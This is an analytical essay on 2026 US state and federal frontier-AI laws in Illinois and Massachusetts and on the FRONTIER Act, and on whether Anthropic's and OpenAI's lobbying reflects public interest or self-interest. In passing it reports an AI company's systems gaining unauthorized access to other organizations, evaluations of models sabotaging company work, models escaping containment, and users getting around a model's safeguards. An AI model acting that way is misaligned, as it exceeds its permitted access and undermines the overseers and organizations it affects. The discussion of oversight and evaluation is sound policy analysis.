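Anthropic opposed SB 3444, although it already published a safety framework and would have qualified for the same immunity. Cesar Fernandez, who runs the company's relations with US state and local governments, told Fortune that transparency laws should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This slightly overstated the bill's immunity, because developers would still have been liable for smaller accidents and for reckless conduct.

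Turning down immunity is better evidence of a public-interest motive than endorsing a disclosure law that adds few new requirements, but it isn't conclusive. Experts told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass, so Anthropic gave up little by opposing it and looked responsible compared with OpenAI. A developer that thinks it is more careful than its competitors also loses an advantage if careless developers no longer have to pay for accidents.

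### OpenAI's explanation

In April, an OpenAI spokesperson defended SB 3444 to WIRED, saying its approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. The argument has some merit, because fear of ruinous lawsuits might keep a company from releasing a useful model. For a similar reason, American law limits what nuclear plant operators pay after an accident, but unlike SB 3444, it provides compensation for victims by requiring operators to carry insurance and contribute to a compensation pool.

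The bill provoked outrage. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, called it a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time", according to a Transformer article that *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reproduces. In mid-May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that the company did not support the shield. Niedermeyer said OpenAI had backed SB 3444 because the bill contributed to a coordinated approach to safety and a path toward matching national standards. The company had been "silent" on the shield, and "some took it as an endorsement".

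The explanation is hard to reconcile with the text, because SB 3444 did not require any developer to publish anything. Publication was only a condition for receiving the shield, so without the shield the bill had almost no content. Niedermeyer's point about matching standards is more plausible, because the bill gave credit to developers that signed the European Union's code or made a testing agreement with a federal agency, much as Lehane had asked California to do in 2025. But those provisions only determined how a developer could qualify for immunity.

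OpenAI gave up little by withdrawing its support. The bill had been before a Senate committee on AI and social media since February, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that on 22 May the Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments committee, where it stalled.

### The bill Anthropic backed first

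SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would have covered large frontier developers and also chatbot providers with at least $25 million in revenue, a million monthly users, and a service that minors were likely to use. Chatbot providers would have had to publish how they assessed and reduced the risk of a chatbot causing a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Munis writes that the bill would have made developers liable for such harm, but the text contains only civil penalties for breaking the bill's own rules.

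The child-safety duties are the part of Anthropic's Illinois position that best fits the theory of raising rivals' costs, because OpenAI's ChatGPT has many more consumer users than Claude. But they would have raised OpenAI's costs only modestly, because the maximum penalty for a chatbot provider was $50,000 per violation and publishing a plan is mostly a fixed cost.

Other parts of the bill would have burdened Anthropic too. SB 3261 banned large developers from using or releasing a model that posed "unreasonable catastrophic risk", including models used only inside the company, and it required a safety plan good enough to prevent such a risk. Anthropic was therefore willing to back much more than disclosure, although a company can safely endorse an ambitious bill if it expects legislators to weaken it.

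They did weaken it. Transformer describes SB 315 as a later version of SB 3261, and the final law has neither the ban nor the child-safety duties:

| | SB 3444 | SB 3261 | SB 315, the final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early supporter | OpenAI | Anthropic | Both |
| Safety framework | Optional, as a condition of immunity | Compulsory | Compulsory from 2028 |
| Child-safety duties | No | Yes | No |
| Ban on unreasonably risky models | No | Yes | No |
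| Yearly compliance audit | No | From 2027 | From 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | None | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Lawsuits over catastrophes | Mostly blocked if the developer met the conditions | Unaffected | Existing rights preserved |
| Maximum penalty for large developers | None for failing to publish | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

It isn't clear who asked for the cuts. In *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI*, published in the Daily Herald, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company had engaged with legislators "as the bill took shape", but she did not say what it had asked for.

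### What SB 315 requires

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

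Illinois defines an incident almost exactly as California does, so if officials had read the definition the same way, a shorter deadline would not have produced a report on the Hugging Face hack. SB 3261 defined incidents more broadly, to include any theft of a frontier model's weights, and any loss of control that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody was hurt.

Only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, although the emergency agency can charge a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a statement of who owns it. Members of the public cannot sue under the act, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact, whereas SB 3444 would have limited those rights. Akerman, a law firm, describes disclosure combined with audits as a familiar and relatively constrained form of regulation. This approach allows Illinois to rely on private experts for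 knowledge the state may lack.

### Who can audit and what it may cost

The developer chooses and pays its own auditor. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The act doesn't require auditors to hold a license. An accounting firm that has hired AI safety researchers could probably qualify, as could a research group that has learned to check compliance.

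Auditors may see unredacted documents and anything else they reasonably need, but the developer can require them to work on its premises and forbid them to copy material or take notes. The auditors must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the state. Illinois's attorney general will therefore have regular evidence of whether developers keep their promises, which California's attorney general lacks.

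The audit cannot strengthen a weak framework, because a developer that promises little can easily comply. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the law's accountability "real, if modest" and urges other states to set standards for what an adequate framework must contain.

Auditors also have no established way of doing this work. The Center for American Entrepreneurship objects in *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) that the infrastructure for credible audits doesn't exist anywhere. That would be a strong argument against requiring audits immediately, but MultiState notes that the 2028 start gave auditors about a year and a half to prepare. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests that the state could help by publishing nonbinding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit.

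The act sets no price for the audit, so any figure is a guess. An audit that took 8,000 hours, the time one company's accounting auditors spent on its internal controls in 2024, would cost $4 million at an assumed $500 an hour. That is 0.8 percent of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, and about 0.006 percent for Anthropic at its August revenue run rate of $65 billion. The developer would also pay for staff time and its share of the state's administrative costs.

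The audit requirement is a poor way for Anthropic to burden its rivals, because a cost of that size won't drive a large developer out of the market and Anthropic has to pay it too. The audit may even cost more for a company with a detailed framework, since the auditor has more precise promises to check.

### Matching laws or stricter ones

Lehane told Politico in May that under OpenAI's "reverse federalism", several big states would "mirror each other" and so create a national standard without Congress. He modeled the plan on data privacy, where technology lobbyists had obtained nearly identical laws in many states. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as giveaways, particularly because people couldn't sue over violations. The frontier AI laws don't let the public sue over violations either. Lehane replied that OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules, and that these states were going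 to regulate AI whatever the company did.

The plan doesn't need many states. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois have about 40 percent of the US AI market but only about 20 percent of the population, according to Capitol News Illinois (2026).

After Illinois passed SB 315, OpenAI's Lehane (2026) argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that every state should require a safety framework with published risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. He warned that further additions would be "policy creep" and said highly technical testing belonged with federal experts. Neither California nor New York required audits, so OpenAI had accepted a stricter standard than the one it started with. OpenAI called SB 315 "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency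 and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind California's SB 53, told Politico he had expected OpenAI to push for an Illinois law without audits. He was pleasantly surprised and thought the company might have made a "deliberate reset". Calvin had little reason to flatter OpenAI, because he had clashed with the company over its lobbying and it had subpoenaed him over his work on SB 53.

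Anthropic thinks transparency alone is no longer enough and wants each new state law to add duties. Terms.Law (2026) calls this a "ratchet", with each state requiring more than the last. SB 315 was close enough to the earlier laws for OpenAI to support it, and it added enough new duties for Anthropic to support it too.

### What each motive would predict

On the public-interest reading, a developer that expects more capable models to be more dangerous should want stricter laws over time, as Anthropic does. It could also sincerely prefer laws that match across jurisdictions. Lehane argues that a patchwork of different laws would take resources away from safety work, especially at small companies, and would be hard for regulators to enforce.

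A company trying to raise its rivals' costs would want more duties too, but it would choose ones its competitors find expensive. The audit doesn't fit that description, while SB 3261's child-safety duties fit it somewhat better. As with New York's law, a matching law would add little to rivals' costs.

A developer that mainly wants to limit its own costs and legal exposure would ask for mild, uniform laws and welcome a liability shield. OpenAI's conduct up to April 2026 fits that description fairly well. That motive doesn't easily explain why the company then endorsed audits, unless it accepted them to avoid something worse, such as SB 3261's ban on risky models.

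OpenAI's later behavior is harder to classify. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), although a stricter California law would no longer match the other two. It then endorsed more California bills, including one on AI-driven biological threats. According to Forkast, Lehane presented this as reverse federalism too, so the term seemed by then to cover almost any state law that OpenAI supported.

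Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reports that the company was also hiring more state lobbyists, including a Republican policy veteran from Meta to cover the Southeast. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, contrasts the company's state lobbying with its president helping to fund a super PAC that wants federal law to displace state AI laws. The two efforts conflict less than they seem to, because Congress could more easily replace state laws that already match.

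OpenAI's support for stricter state laws had limits. When Massachusetts senators proposed independent evaluations of catastrophic risk, Anthropic supported the idea, while OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

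## Massachusetts in 2026: outside evaluations every 120 days

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate voted to make the largest AI developers hire outsiders to test how dangerous their models are, at least once every 120 days. Anthropic supports the proposal, while OpenAI and Google oppose it. The House has not agreed to it, and the proposal will lapse unless both chambers pass the same text by 5 January 2027.

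### From disclosure to independent evaluation

The proposal began as a near-copy of California's SB 53 inside an economic development bill. The committee's version, *Senate No. 3178*, keeps California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and, for most duties, $500 million in yearly revenue. Only the attorney general could seek penalties, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill defines a reportable incident more broadly than California does, and much as Illinois's SB 3261 does, so the 2026 hack of Hugging Face would have been more likely to qualify.

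Massachusetts State Senator Michael Rush's amendment of 23 July, *Senate No. 3224* (2026), added the outside checks. Large developers would have to publish a risk report at least every 180 days, covering the models they have released and any model used inside the company that is materially more capable than those. The report would have to include enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the danger.

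The developer would have to engage an independent evaluator within 30 days of publishing each risk report, and an evaluation would have to take place at least every 120 days. A company that updated its risk report only every 180 days would need about four evaluations a year, because it would need one after each report and another before the next report to meet the 120-day rule. If it updated the report every 120 days, it would need only three.

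Evaluators would assess each type of catastrophic risk and how far the models could automate AI research, since that automation might make dangers grow faster than a company can monitor them. They would also say whether they disagreed with the developer's own risk report. The developer would have to give them its most capable models and unredacted documents, and answer reasonable questions, though it could place the same restrictions on them as on an auditor in Illinois. The evaluators would publish their findings, with redactions for trade secrets and security.

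The bill would also require a yearly compliance audit, much like the one Illinois requires. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, notes that the state could not use the evaluators' findings to halt AI development. The attorney general could, however, use them as evidence of materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which the bill bans.

Rush's amendment, however, did not add failing to hire an evaluator to the list of violations that carry a fine. That list includes missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the developer's own framework. The attorney general might argue that a missing evaluation is a missing document, but the evaluator, not the developer, publishes the evaluation report.

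### How much outside testing the companies already commission

Anthropic could endorse SB 53 without changing much, so its endorsement was weak evidence of its motives. The Massachusetts proposal is a better test of motives because no developer is known to commission full outside evaluations of catastrophic risk on a fixed schedule.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let outsiders test some models. METR and Apollo Research, another group that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. Apollo tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 that year, and METR reviewed an Anthropic report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. Google said that Apollo had assessed Gemini 3 and that the British government's AI Security Institute had received early access to it. These arrangements were voluntary, so a company could decline to repeat them, and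 most were timed around a release.

Anthropic would probably have to add the least. Its February 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy already commits it to publishing risk reports similar to the one in Rush's amendment every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It would have to extend outside review to every report and let the reviewers test its models. OpenAI and Google, which mainly report on one model at a time, would also have to produce the company-wide report. Google might have slightly more to do than OpenAI because it has published less about what its outside testers found. Meta and xAI, whose safety reporting was thinner before SB 53, would probably have to change the most.

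The fees would be modest for any of them. If an evaluation occupied ten specialists for two months at $50,000 each a month, it would cost $1 million, or $4 million for four a year. That is 0.8 percent of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, and about half an hour's revenue for Anthropic at its August run rate of $65 billion a year. The developers would also have to devote staff time to the evaluations and risk embarrassing findings.

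### Anthropic's case for outside evaluators

At an event sponsored by Anthropic, Brian Peters, the company's head of North American government affairs, said that "AI companies should not be grading their own homework" (Moberg 2026, *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*). Peters argued that an independent evaluator must verify a company's claim that its technology is safe, and that the government needs the power to step in. The Massachusetts proposal would provide the evaluator but would not give the government that power. Peters's colleague Cesar Fernandez nevertheless called it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", according to Ryan.

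The argument that developers should not grade their own homework is a good one for this bill. If a developer commits in its framework to only a superficial test of whether its model can help with biological weapons, a compliance auditor can check only that the developer ran the test. An outside evaluator could run a better test and publish the result.

Anthropic's position has changed considerably since 2025, when it did not ask California to restore the audits that legislators had cut from SB 53. The change roughly follows the timetable for stricter rules that Amodei gave in 2024, but it also came after Anthropic's revenue had grown enough to make the expense trivial.

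Encode and the Secure AI Project, two of the groups behind SB 53, also support the proposal, and the Secure AI Project has written to the legislators negotiating the final text, PYMNTS reports. Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions, said at the Anthropic event that states should not have to legislate on AI but would continue to do so until a federal law was in place.

### OpenAI's objection: delay and confusion

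OpenAI says the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect the public against the dangers legislators fear. This concern is serious in principle, because if attackers already have capable models, more systems are exposed each week that defenders wait for a better one.

But the amendment doesn't make a developer wait for an evaluation before it releases a model. The evaluations are scheduled by the calendar and the risk reports, so a company could release a defensive model months before outsiders examine it. The evaluations could still cause some delay, because the engineers who answer the evaluators' questions may also prepare releases, and a cautious company might hold back a new model while a critical report was pending. OpenAI would have a much stronger case against a bill that required approval before release.

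Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of US state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers. He told Ryan that the Massachusetts evaluations would be like taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months. He is right that they would be more intrusive, though evaluators would run tests and ask questions rather than take anything apart. His comparison also suggests why an audit may not be enough, since a car could pass that yearly inspection with a faulty engine.

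Fowler's other objection was that inconsistency between states "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion". OpenAI wrote to the negotiators and to Finegold on 18 and 19 August, asking Massachusetts to copy Illinois, and later said it wanted independent assessments handled federally, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). Federal testers have access to classified information about weapons that a private evaluator may lack. But an evaluation that only one state requires adds to a developer's duties without conflicting with them. A company could obey both the Illinois and Massachusetts rules, and send the same evaluation to any other state that asked for one.

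In the same month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, so it did not oppose every departure from a common standard. It had already begun to meet the rules it wanted in California, while the Massachusetts evaluations would have required new work. One could similarly suspect that Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year earlier because the law would require little new work from it.

### Google's objection: no agreed tests

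Google objects that no testing standards exist yet, so both the results and a developer's compliance would be uncertain, according to Shopifreaks' summary of an article in The Information. Meta made a similar complaint about SB 1047 in 2024.

Google is right about the results, because two competent evaluators could give the same model different tests and disagree about how dangerous it is. Rush's amendment requires the attorney general to publish standards for who may be an evaluator, but not a standard set of tests, and allows a year to develop the plan. Illinois gave its auditors until 2028, but the Massachusetts evaluations would start on 1 January 2027, or 180 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Unless the negotiators change the dates, the first evaluators could therefore begin before the state has decided who qualifies.

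The objection that developers could not be sure they were complying is weaker. A developer would comply by hiring a suitable evaluator, providing access and answering questions, and it would not be fined simply because the evaluator thought its model dangerous. Evaluators would also have to publish their methods, which could help the field settle on better tests.

Finding enough evaluators may be harder. If the proposal covers the same five to eight companies as California's law, they would together need 15 to 32 evaluations a year, at three or four each. If each evaluation took 20 person-months, as in the cost estimate above, the work would occupy about 25 to 53 specialists full time. That seems achievable, though many people with the right skills work for the developers or recently did.

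The fees could also compromise evaluators' independence. The amendment forbids an evaluator to depend financially on the developer, yet lets the developer choose the evaluator and pay it market rates. A small research group that earned $4 million a year from one company might hesitate to criticize it, and the mixed record of accounting auditors gives some reason for caution. Evaluators would have to disclose their funding to the attorney general, who would also try to arrange pooled funding if the legislature provided any.

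Two technology trade groups have opposed a weaker requirement than these, a yearly audit in a related Massachusetts bill. CCIA and SIIA (2026) wrote to legislators that the audit raised "significant practical and implementation concerns".

### A small part of a stalled bill

The House passed its economic development bill by 148 votes to 2 in early July (Katzen, 2026, *Beacon Hill Roll Call*). The bill contains no frontier AI provisions. A proposed House amendment (Massachusetts Legislature, *Amendment #166 to H5562*) would have covered frontier developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly spending on AI research. Unlike the revenue thresholds in other states, the spending test would have imposed the main duties on a well-funded start-up before it had much revenue.

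The Senate approved its version just after midnight on 24 July. It authorizes $575 million of borrowing and has 365 policy sections, 105 more than the House's, according to the Massachusetts Taxpayers Foundation's *MTF Summary of the Senate Mass Wins Act* (2026). One of the sections that don't concern AI is a disputed change to a tax rebate that voters had approved. Negotiators could drop the AI rules to win something else, or the bill could fail over a matter unrelated to AI.

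Three senators, including Finegold, and three representatives have been negotiating the bill since 30 July. In early December, Michlewitz, the House's budget chief, said legislators might not finish all 12 of the bills then in negotiation, while his Senate counterpart, Rodrigues, was optimistic (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). The legislature can still vote because new rules allow formal sessions on negotiated bills after the old 31 July deadline (Healy, 2026, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*). If the bill doesn't pass by 5 January, supporters would have to start again with a new one.

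Governor Maura Healey would also have to agree. She left such rules out of her original proposal, and she is trying to attract AI companies to the state and keep start-up founders from leaving.

### What Anthropic risks by supporting it

Anthropic's support counts against the claim that it only wants laws that codify what it already does. It would have to let outsiders examine its most capable models several times a year and publish their disagreements with it. Anthropic has disclosed that its own systems gained unauthorized access to other organizations, so it can't count on a favorable report. A critical report might also hurt Anthropic more than it would hurt Meta, because customers and employees choose Anthropic partly for its reputation for being careful.

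Anthropic could still hope to gain at its rivals' expense. The fees are too small to push a large competitor out of the market, but published findings might affect sales. If a bank were choosing between two models of similar quality and price, an evaluator's doubts about one could lead it to buy the other. A developer would welcome frequent public comparisons if it expected the best results, but also if it only wanted every company to be tested. Anthropic already writes risk reports, which helps it under either motive.

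The endorsement may also have cost Anthropic little. If the company thought the proposal had a one-in-four chance of becoming law, its expected fees would be about $1 million a year, and it would earn goodwill from safety groups even if the bill failed. This argument would be more persuasive if Anthropic mainly risked paying fees. It mostly risks its reputation and some control over what the public learns about its models, though only if the bill passes.

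Anthropic's later conduct could provide better evidence. It could commission evaluations on the terms of Rush's amendment without a law, and fear of being undercut is a poor reason to wait when the fees equal half an hour's revenue. Its private requests to the negotiators would also be informative, especially if the negotiators offered to keep the yearly audit and drop the evaluations.

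## Anthropic's leaked federal bill and the replacement of state laws

While Anthropic was backing outside evaluations in Massachusetts, it was showing congressional offices a draft federal bill that would have displaced state laws of that kind. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026. AI safety advocates who had often sided with Anthropic attacked the draft, and within days the company promised to rewrite part of it.

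### Floors, ceilings and the FRONTIER Act

Congress can write a federal standard as a floor, which states may exceed, or as a ceiling, which they may not. If a federal law required a yearly audit, Massachusetts could still demand an outside evaluation every 120 days under a floor, but not under a ceiling.

Technology companies have mostly wanted federal law to limit what states can require. In December 2025 a coalition of them, backed by the White House's AI chief, apparently failed to get a ban on state AI regulation into a defense bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Anthropic opposed several such attempts and held that Congress should override state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard.

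The FRONTIER Act offers an exchange of that kind. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more members of each party (Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It grew out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that proposal the best federal framework so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it swept away so many state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation titled its response to the new bill *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

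LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in a House committee. If it doesn't pass by early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a new Congress. Democrats will control that Congress, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

### What Anthropic's draft would have done

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describe the draft's main provisions. They compare with the text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) as follows:

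| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate developers | Anyone who registers with the Commerce Department and certifies their own fitness | Organizations that Commerce licenses |
| Who can stop a dangerous model | A federal court, if Commerce persuades it | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |
| Who can set stricter standards later | Only Congress | Commerce, within limits |
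| State frontier AI laws | Mostly displaced, and states could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Mostly displaced |

Under Anthropic's draft, a developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". He is probably right, because a developer that has to buy an evaluation but can buy it from anyone has little reason to pay extra for a more rigorous one.

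The FRONTIER Act requires the Commerce Department to find that an evaluator is independent of the AI industry and has an adequate plan before licensing it. Commerce must revoke the license if models the evaluator approved turn out to be poorly protected, unless the evaluator had warned of the problem and the developer ignored it. The threat of revocation gives evaluators a reason to be strict. But the bill also protects them from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they commit willful misconduct, so a careless evaluator could lose its license but would not have to compensate victims.

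Only "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a licensed evaluator, with a new report at least every six months. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a safety framework and a yearly compliance audit. A frontier developer that earned $20 million and spent $400 million on AI in each of those years would therefore have to comply, although its revenue is far below California's threshold.

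Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a catastrophe. The draft copies its thresholds for deaths and damage from California's law. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, whatever an independent evaluator had already found. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public.

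The FRONTIER Act uses the same thresholds for deaths and damage as Anthropic's draft, so critics who think they are too high can make the same objection to both. The main difference is that the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act faster, by issuing a provisional order that takes effect when the developer receives it, before any argument over it. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a released model gives expert help with a dangerous virus. Both bills give the evaluator up to 72 hours to tell Commerce. The Secretary could then act the same day under the FRONTIER Act, but under Anthropic's draft anyone could keep using the model while Commerce prepared its case and a judge considered it.

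Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it required the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. Commerce would have to prove an imminent catastrophic risk to get an order, so a judge would be unlikely to overlook the danger. But a developer's lawyers could cite a list of harms that count against blocking, while Commerce would have no equivalent list.

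Under the draft, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. With the state laws gone, only Congress could make the rules stricter. This is an odd choice for Anthropic, because Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, told Hashim that a law displacing many state safety laws should at least create federal rules "that can evolve in time".

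The FRONTIER Act gives Commerce 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and requires it to review them every year. However, Commerce may raise the thresholds for who must comply but may not lower them, so a dangerous model trained with slightly less than 10^26 operations would stay outside the law until Congress amended it.

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both displace most of the disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois. According to BillTrack50, the FRONTIER Act preempts state rules on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting but leaves consumer protection and the protection of minors to the states. It also lets state attorneys general sue developers for violating the federal law. Anthropic's draft would have left child-safety and civil-rights laws in place but prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because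 of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft "likely makes it harder than under existing law" to get a court order against a frontier model.

The draft was better than the FRONTIER Act in some respects. Hashim credits it with good provisions on developers' security, and with ways to handle models that escape containment and the risks of automated AI research. A containment rule was worth having after that summer's hack of Hugging Face, and it would have applied to Anthropic too. A company that cared only about avoiding duties would have left these provisions out.

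### Anthropic's explanations

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded the same weekend, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said lawmakers had wanted to see Anthropic's June policy framework as a bill, so the company turned it into one and shared the draft with a few congressional offices. He added that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted.

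The June framework had sounded tougher than the leaked bill based on it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that the framework accompanied a call for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance. When the bill leaked, many critics instead complained that it was too weak.

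Cimino said preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". He promised to revise the text to make clear that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He defended going to court to halt a model, because the power to do so is substantial and officials might abuse it. But he agreed that the standard of proof could not be so high that nobody ever used the power. He also thought it was probably time to reconsider the harm thresholds.

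Cimino had compared the court procedure to emergency orders in workplace safety, but Mowshowitz replied that workplace regulators can get a temporary order without notifying the employer first. He also thought AI required faster action than workplace hazards do, because a mistake might be impossible to undo. More broadly, he argued that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for. A legislator seeking a compromise between Anthropic and a less cautious developer would start from Anthropic's draft and weaken it, so in his view a mild draft was a serious mistake even if Anthropic privately hoped for more.

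In early December, Amodei gave his account in a long post on X, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) published in full in Chinese translation. He took responsibility for two mistakes: Anthropic had packaged the text to look like a complete bill, and the preemption language was too broad. He wrote that he had not read the draft because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. If it had been, he said, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington discussing it with members of Congress.

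This is believable, but it conflicts with another part of the post. Amodei also wrote that he told his team to go ahead because he wanted to show that Anthropic was serious about its framework. Lawmakers who received the draft could reasonably have taken it as Anthropic's position. Whether Amodei read it matters much more for judging him than for judging what his company asked Congress to do.

Amodei also argued that the draft was a small part of Anthropic's record. He said he had spent weeks on California's SB 1047 in 2024, writing several alternative versions himself and phoning Newsom to repeat the company's cautious support. He also said that Anthropic had contributed a stronger early draft of SB 53 in 2025, and that the bill's authors weakened the law because they needed at least one other large AI company to stay neutral. If so, competitors were more responsible for the weakening than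 Anthropic was, but Amodei has an obvious interest in saying so and did not name the other company.

He promised that Anthropic would now support compulsory testing and audits, employee-like access for evaluators, waiting periods to slow the use of AI systems to improve their own successors, and rules that could delay or block dangerous releases. He also said federal law should mainly set minimum standards that states can exceed. This is much closer to what the critics wanted in October, though Anthropic adopted it after the backlash and after voters had given control of Congress to the party more interested in regulation.

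### Whom the draft would have protected

The theory of raising rivals' costs explains the draft poorly. The draft's evaluations would have applied to Anthropic as well as OpenAI and Google, and would have cost each of them little because developers could have chosen undemanding evaluators. Preempting state laws would have reduced rivals' costs by sparing them from following different rules in each state. The limits on blocking dangerous models would have protected competitors' models as well as Anthropic's.

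Self-protection explains Anthropic's draft better. At its August revenue run rate of $65 billion a year, Anthropic takes in $1.25 billion a week. If a government order stopped a model that brought in half of that, the company would lose about $625 million a week, more than 150 times the $4 million that four outside evaluations a year might cost. A developer concerned about its finances would worry far more about who can block a model than about who inspects it, and the draft's strongest limits were on the power to block models.

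Hashim thinks the draft came from a company that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its most advanced models, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026). Officials had found that users could get around the safeguards on Fable 5, a model Anthropic had released days earlier. Anthropic responded by suspending access for everyone, according to The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026). Amodei said that the government should be able to restrict dangerous technology, but that its concern in this case was vague and based on a misunderstanding.

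Some of Anthropic's opponents also disliked the order. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026) reports that Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, two analysts who generally favor light regulation, criticized the government's escalation "even if you disagree with Anthropic's regulatory strategy".

Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon, which had rejected its attempt to prevent the use of Claude for autonomous lethal warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The government labeled the company a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its technology. A district court put both measures on hold as probably unlawful, according to Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments*. But in September 2026 an appeals court upheld a similar designation made under a different law, the law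 firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported.

After these disputes, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge to review the Commerce Department's orders, and more reason than its competitors, which had not received any. If Anthropic saw a 10 percent chance each year of an unjustified two-week suspension of all its models, its expected loss would be $250 million a year. A rival on better terms with the White House might put the chance at 1 percent. The court procedure would then be worth ten times as much to Anthropic as to a rival of equal size, and it would not raise the rival's costs.

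Fear of the Trump administration doesn't explain the whole draft, though. It doesn't explain why evaluators should certify themselves, or why state courts should lose the power to suspend a model, since the orders Anthropic objected to came from Washington. Cimino also said the draft left export controls and other national security powers unchanged. An order aimed at foreign nationals looks a lot like an export control, so the draft might not have prevented the order Anthropic had most reason to resent.

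Cimino said the bill included preemption because some members of Congress would not vote for an AI law unless it restrained other regulation. That explains why Anthropic would give up state laws, but not why it asked for so little in return when Obernolte and Trahan's bipartisan bill already combined similar preemption with licensed evaluators and emergency orders.

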